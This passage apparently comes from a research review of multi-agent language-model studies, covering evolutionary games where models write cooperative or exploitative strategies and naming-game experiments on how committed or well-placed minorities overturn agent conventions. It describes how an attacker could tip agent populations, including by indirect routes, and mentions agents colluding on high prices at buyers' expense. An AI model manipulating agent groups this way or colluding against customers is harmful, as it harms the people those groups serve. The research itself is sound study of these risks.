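|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative | 20% | Exploitative | 12% |
| Collective risk | Exploitative | 52% | Exploitative | 20% |
| Common resource | Collective | 73% | Exploitative | 5% |

The payoff columns run from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best. In all 100 simulations of each setting, the most common combination had the attitude shown. Exploitative Claude strategies won most often. In groups of four, no combination reached a 75% share, so "winning" there only means being the most common after 200 generations.

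Small groups can protect cooperation by chance. If half of the users choose a collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four contains only collective agents, and its members may earn enough for others to copy them. A random group of 64 would practically never contain only collective agents.

### Do newer models make outcomes worse?

Zúñiga Bolívar points out that this seems to conflict with the replication, in which newer models were about as cooperative as their predecessors. In runs with a balanced start and no errors, aggressive agents took over 2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the same conditions, they took over 2% of the time with GPT-5.4 Mini and 14% with ChatGPT-4o. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or the way agents copy each other could explain the difference.

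The comparison of old and new models in the group study is weaker evidence about model generations, because the two sets also differ in developer, size and training. Some of the older models didn't do what the prompt asked. Mistral's collective and exploitative strategies were almost indistinguishable, and DeepSeek's exploitative strategies often cooperated. A group does better if its members ignore a request to exploit one another, but this is little evidence that the older model is safer in general. The replication is a better test of change between generations because it compares models from the same developer, though it covers only two companies.

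The two results may also reflect the same ability. A newer model that follows instructions more closely will write a more aggressive strategy when asked for one. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 30% of rounds, and GPT-5.4 Mini's did so in less than 1%. In a two-player game, the other player can retaliate directly against such a strategy. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 1.08 per round against its cooperative ones, which earned 3.00 among themselves, so selection removed the aggressive strategies.

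Retaliation works less well in a large group. A member of a 64-player public goods game who stops contributing gains 0.97 per round and lowers every other member's payoff by 0.03. The others can punish that member only by withholding their own contributions, which hurts everyone. An aggressive strategy that would fail against one partner can therefore succeed in a large group.

The two studies also used different opponents. In the replication, aggressive strategies faced only cooperative strategies from the same model. In the group study, all six models competed, so Claude's exploitative strategies could also gain from other models' more trusting strategies.

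A revised version of the group study supports the view that group size matters more than the age of the models. Its evolutionary simulations use only recent models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini). When each agent played 16 games per generation, collective agents made up 19% to 54% of the population in groups of four, depending on the game, and 9% to 20% in groups of 64. In the public goods game, the group payoff for these same models fell from 63% of the possible range in groups of four to 4% in groups of 64. To find out whether newer models make large groups worse off, researchers would need to test successive models from one developer in the same group game.

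### What these designs leave out

In the two-player studies that use a Moran process, an attitude that disappears from the population never returns, so the results depend heavily on the starting population. For example, populations using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default strategies became all-aggressive in 36% of error-free runs that began with an aggressive majority, but in only 4% of those that began with a balanced population.

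With continuing mutation, the starting population would eventually stop mattering. If aggressive and non-aggressive mutants were equally common, the rare-mutation formula and the payoffs for those strategies imply that the population would be all-aggressive about 2% of the time without errors and 14% with them. With ChatGPT-4o's default strategies, it would be all-aggressive about 30% of the time without errors.

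More frequent mutation could change these results again. In the simulations described earlier, Nowak found that frequent mutation can help populations escape defection. He notes that Tkadlec and colleagues also found that mutation promotes cooperation between repeat partners. The group study includes frequent mutation, but its mutants only switch to another of the same 12 combinations of model and attitude.

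Writing strategies in advance also limits what selection can do. In the two-player design, an agent draws a new strategy for every match, so selection can favour the cooperative attitude but not the specific cooperative strategy that recovers best from errors. A developer could pick out that strategy, or a model could rewrite its strategy after seeing how a match went. Developers and models could do the same with aggressive strategies, so it isn't clear whether cooperative or aggressive agents would benefit more.

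A prompt is an unreliable way to give an agent a disposition. In the payoff-scaling study, when every payoff shown was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. In the revised group study's common resource game, asking for a "collective" strategy produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those requested as "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial".

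A model may also refuse to write an aggressive strategy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often declined when the story was about academics deciding whether to share their findings, so Willis and colleagues changed the story to commercial engineering. Such refusals could make aggressive agents rarer in practice, but the experiment sets their starting number in advance.

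## Conventions among language-model agents and the minorities that overturn them

Agents that each adjust to the partners they meet can come to behave alike, even if none copies or replaces another. The group settles on a convention, one of several possible stable patterns of coordination. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with the naming game. At each step, a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both get 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five interactions and the points it earned. The prompt describes a game against one other player and never mentions a group, so nothing in it encourages the agents to seek wider agreement.

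When the agents had ten letters to choose from, most early pairs chose different letters. Then one letter became more common than the others, and soon everyone used it. Groups of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents agreed within 15 rounds, and Llama-2-70B groups took longer. A round is 24 interactions, or about two per agent. Llama-3 agents also agreed in groups of 200, and when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

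Agreement on any letter is a strict equilibrium. Agreement gives the same payoff whichever letter is chosen, and no letter is risk-dominant, so the theories in the earlier sections give no reason to expect one letter to win more often.

### A preference that single agents don't show

Groups settle on some letters more often than others. When the choice was between Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M, as did all 40 Llama-3 groups, 36 of 40 Llama-2 groups, and 26 of 40 Claude groups. If both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as Claude's would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence of a bias in Claude groups is weak.

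Ashery and colleagues traced how the bias arises among Llama-3.1 agents:

1. In its first interaction, an agent chooses each letter about half the time.
2. In its second, it nearly always repeats its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch, much like win-stay, lose-shift. Overall, agents still choose the two letters about equally often.
3. In its third, an agent may have two mismatches behind it. If it played M and then Q, it goes back to M 85% of the time. If it played Q and then M, it goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Across all the likely histories, agents now choose M 56% of the time.

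From then on, agents encounter M more often, so choosing M leads to more matches, which makes them repeat it. A test on an agent with no history would not reveal this bias.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how four models choose between two words after every possible history of up to five interactions, which let them simulate very large groups without running the models again. Interaction sometimes strengthened individual agents' existing preferences and sometimes reversed them. Outcomes became more predictable as groups grew, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with a few dozen agents may therefore show two possible conventions when a large deployment would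 always reach the same one.

Flint and colleagues found that in very large groups, usually either only one convention is stable, or both are stable but agents with empty memories start in the basin of attraction of the same one. Which convention the group adopts therefore depends on where it starts and how the model responds to its history, not on which convention would last longest under rare errors.

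### How many committed agents it takes

To test how firmly a group holds a convention, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter. They then added a committed minority of agents that always choose the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the whole group.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
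|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents, the group stayed in a mixed state. The Llama-3 figures come from only three runs per experiment, with a memory of three interactions instead of five, so they are not fully comparable with the others.

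The zero means that Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q even with no committed agents, although agreement on Q is a strict equilibrium. A strict equilibrium is stable only if agents respond to their payoffs.

Earlier theoretical models put the threshold between 10% and 40%, and a 2018 experiment with people by Centola and colleagues found about 25%. It may seem surprising that less than half is enough when both letters pay the same. The reason is that each agent remembers only a few partners. Suppose agents choose the best reply to their last five partners, and so switch once three of the five have used the new letter. If a share $x$ of all choices use the new letter, the chance of this is

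$$f(x) = 10x^3 - 15x^4 + 6x^5.$$

If a share $p$ of a large group is committed to the new letter, the group can settle only where $x = p + (1-p)f(x)$. Here $x$ is the share of all agents using the new letter, and $f(x)$ is the share of uncommitted agents who use it when the overall share is $x$. Once $p$ exceeds about 16.5%, the only solution is $x = 1$, so the whole group switches to the new letter. If agents remember only three partners, the threshold falls to 11%.

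Claude's threshold of 21% is fairly close to this prediction. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) also found that a similar rule, in which each agent plays the best reply to its partners' recent choices, described how Gemini 2.0 Flash agents behaved well. But a rule that treats the letters alike cannot explain why M is so much harder to overturn than Q in the Llama groups. That difference arises because the models respond unevenly to histories that are identical except that the two letters are swapped.

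### Why commitment works faster than random errors

Standard stochastic stability analysis assumes that errors are rare and independent, but committed agents deviate every time, and all in the same direction. In the example of the 21 stag hunters, the group stops hunting stag when six members hunt hare in the same period. Suppose some members always hunt hare and the others err 1% of the time.

| Permanent hare hunters | Further errors needed to leave stag | Average wait |
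|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 21 million periods |
| 1 | 5 | 730,000 periods |
| 2 | 4 | 29,000 periods |
| 3 | 3 | 1,400 periods |
| 4 | 2 | 81 periods |
| 5 | 1 | 7 periods |
| 6 | 0 | None |

With six permanent hare hunters, hare is already the best reply for everyone else. The group can't return to stag, because that takes 16 stag hunters and only 15 agents are free to switch. Moving the others in the other direction, from hare to stag, without any errors would take 16 permanent stag hunters, about three quarters of the group.

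Even temporary errors can have a similar effect if several agents make them together. Suppose six of the hunters run on the same model, and a shared fault makes all six hunt hare in 1% of periods. The group then stops hunting stag after about 100 periods on average. In stochastic stability terms, the six errors count as one, so the resistance falls from six to one.

If all 21 ran on that model and the fault reversed whatever they meant to do, a single fault would also move them from hare to stag. They would then spend about half their time at each. The prediction that noise favours hare therefore depends on agents making errors independently, which is doubtful when many run on the same model.

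### Tests with other models, prompts and memories

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game independently with each of 12 open-weight models, all small enough for one consumer graphics card. With ten of the models, groups of 24 agents formed conventions. A committed minority of 20% was enough to overturn the convention for two models, while five required 30% or 40%, and 40% was not enough for two others. None of the thresholds fell in the range of 21% to 25% found in people, although the study tried only a few minority sizes.

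Small changes to the prompt greatly changed how often groups formed a convention. Presenting an agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence cut the share of Phi-3 groups that formed one from 90% to zero. Giving agents a self-interested persona raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B groups that did so from zero to 100%.

The order of the names mattered too. With a fixed list, agents from several models agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. They seemed to be recalling a known result instead of negotiating. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth agreed in only two of three runs. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent at every interaction, so list order cannot explain their results.

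Barrie and Törnberg raised a related objection to the original study, that the models may recognise a coordination game from their training data and reproduce the expected outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model following a memorised script would stick to an established name, so committed minorities would fail to change it. They also point out that if agents kept the first name that worked, as the models recommend when asked, different pairs would use different names. These are good reasons to think the agents respond to their partners. The models may still have learned how to respond from their training data, but this matters little for predicting what groups of them will do.

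Memory can help or hinder agreement, depending on the network connecting the agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents on eight fixed networks, each agent with three neighbours, and varied memory from two to ten interactions. With longer memories, agents took longer to settle in decentralised networks. In centralised or clustered networks they settled faster, but often on several local conventions instead of one.

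### Well-placed minorities and indirect routes

A small minority can overturn a convention if its members have many connections. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on a network where a few agents had far more neighbours than the rest. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention was 16% when they were placed at random, 3% when they had the most connections, and 35% when they had the fewest.

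Tests in which any agent can meet any other may make a convention look harder to overturn than it would be if agents met only fixed neighbours. For Phi-4 agents, the median minority share needed to overturn the favoured word fell from 29% in such tests to 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. For Llama-3.1 agents, however, it rose from 24% to 31%.

An attacker can also overturn a convention by way of an intermediate one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the thresholds for moving large simulated groups between every pair of eight emotion words. Among agents using a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move everyone from one word to another, while the reverse change required more than 63%. Some changes that were impossible directly became possible in two steps. This resembles the chains of small steps in Ellison's theory, but the two thresholds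 added up to less than the direct one in fewer than 10% of two-step routes.

Flint and colleagues found that when a third word was available and a direct change was possible, the group often completed the change even after the committed agents stopped promoting the new word. In 3% to 13% of cases, stopping early let the third word take over instead.

### When one convention is better than another

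In all these naming games, agents who match get the same reward whichever name they choose. The experiments therefore test whether a convention persists, but not whether good conventions replace bad ones.

In theory, a difference in payoffs could greatly change how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. Suppose a match on the new letter earned 200 points instead of 100. Agents who chose the best reply to their last five partners would then switch once two of the five had used the new letter. By the same calculation as before, a committed minority of about 3% could establish the better letter, but restoring the worse one would take about 40%.

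But language models may not follow this rule. The DeepSeek agents' thresholds of 3% and 63% differ by even more, although both words had the same payoff. A model's bias towards one word could therefore outweigh a difference in payoffs and keep a group on the worse convention. An experiment could test this by giving a higher payoff to the word a model disfavours.

The choice of name also doesn't affect anyone outside the group. If the agents were sellers and the convention were a high price, buyers would benefit from a committed minority that kept charging less. These sellers would never adapt, unlike the newcomers in Cahyono's experiment, whose partners often drew them back into collusion.
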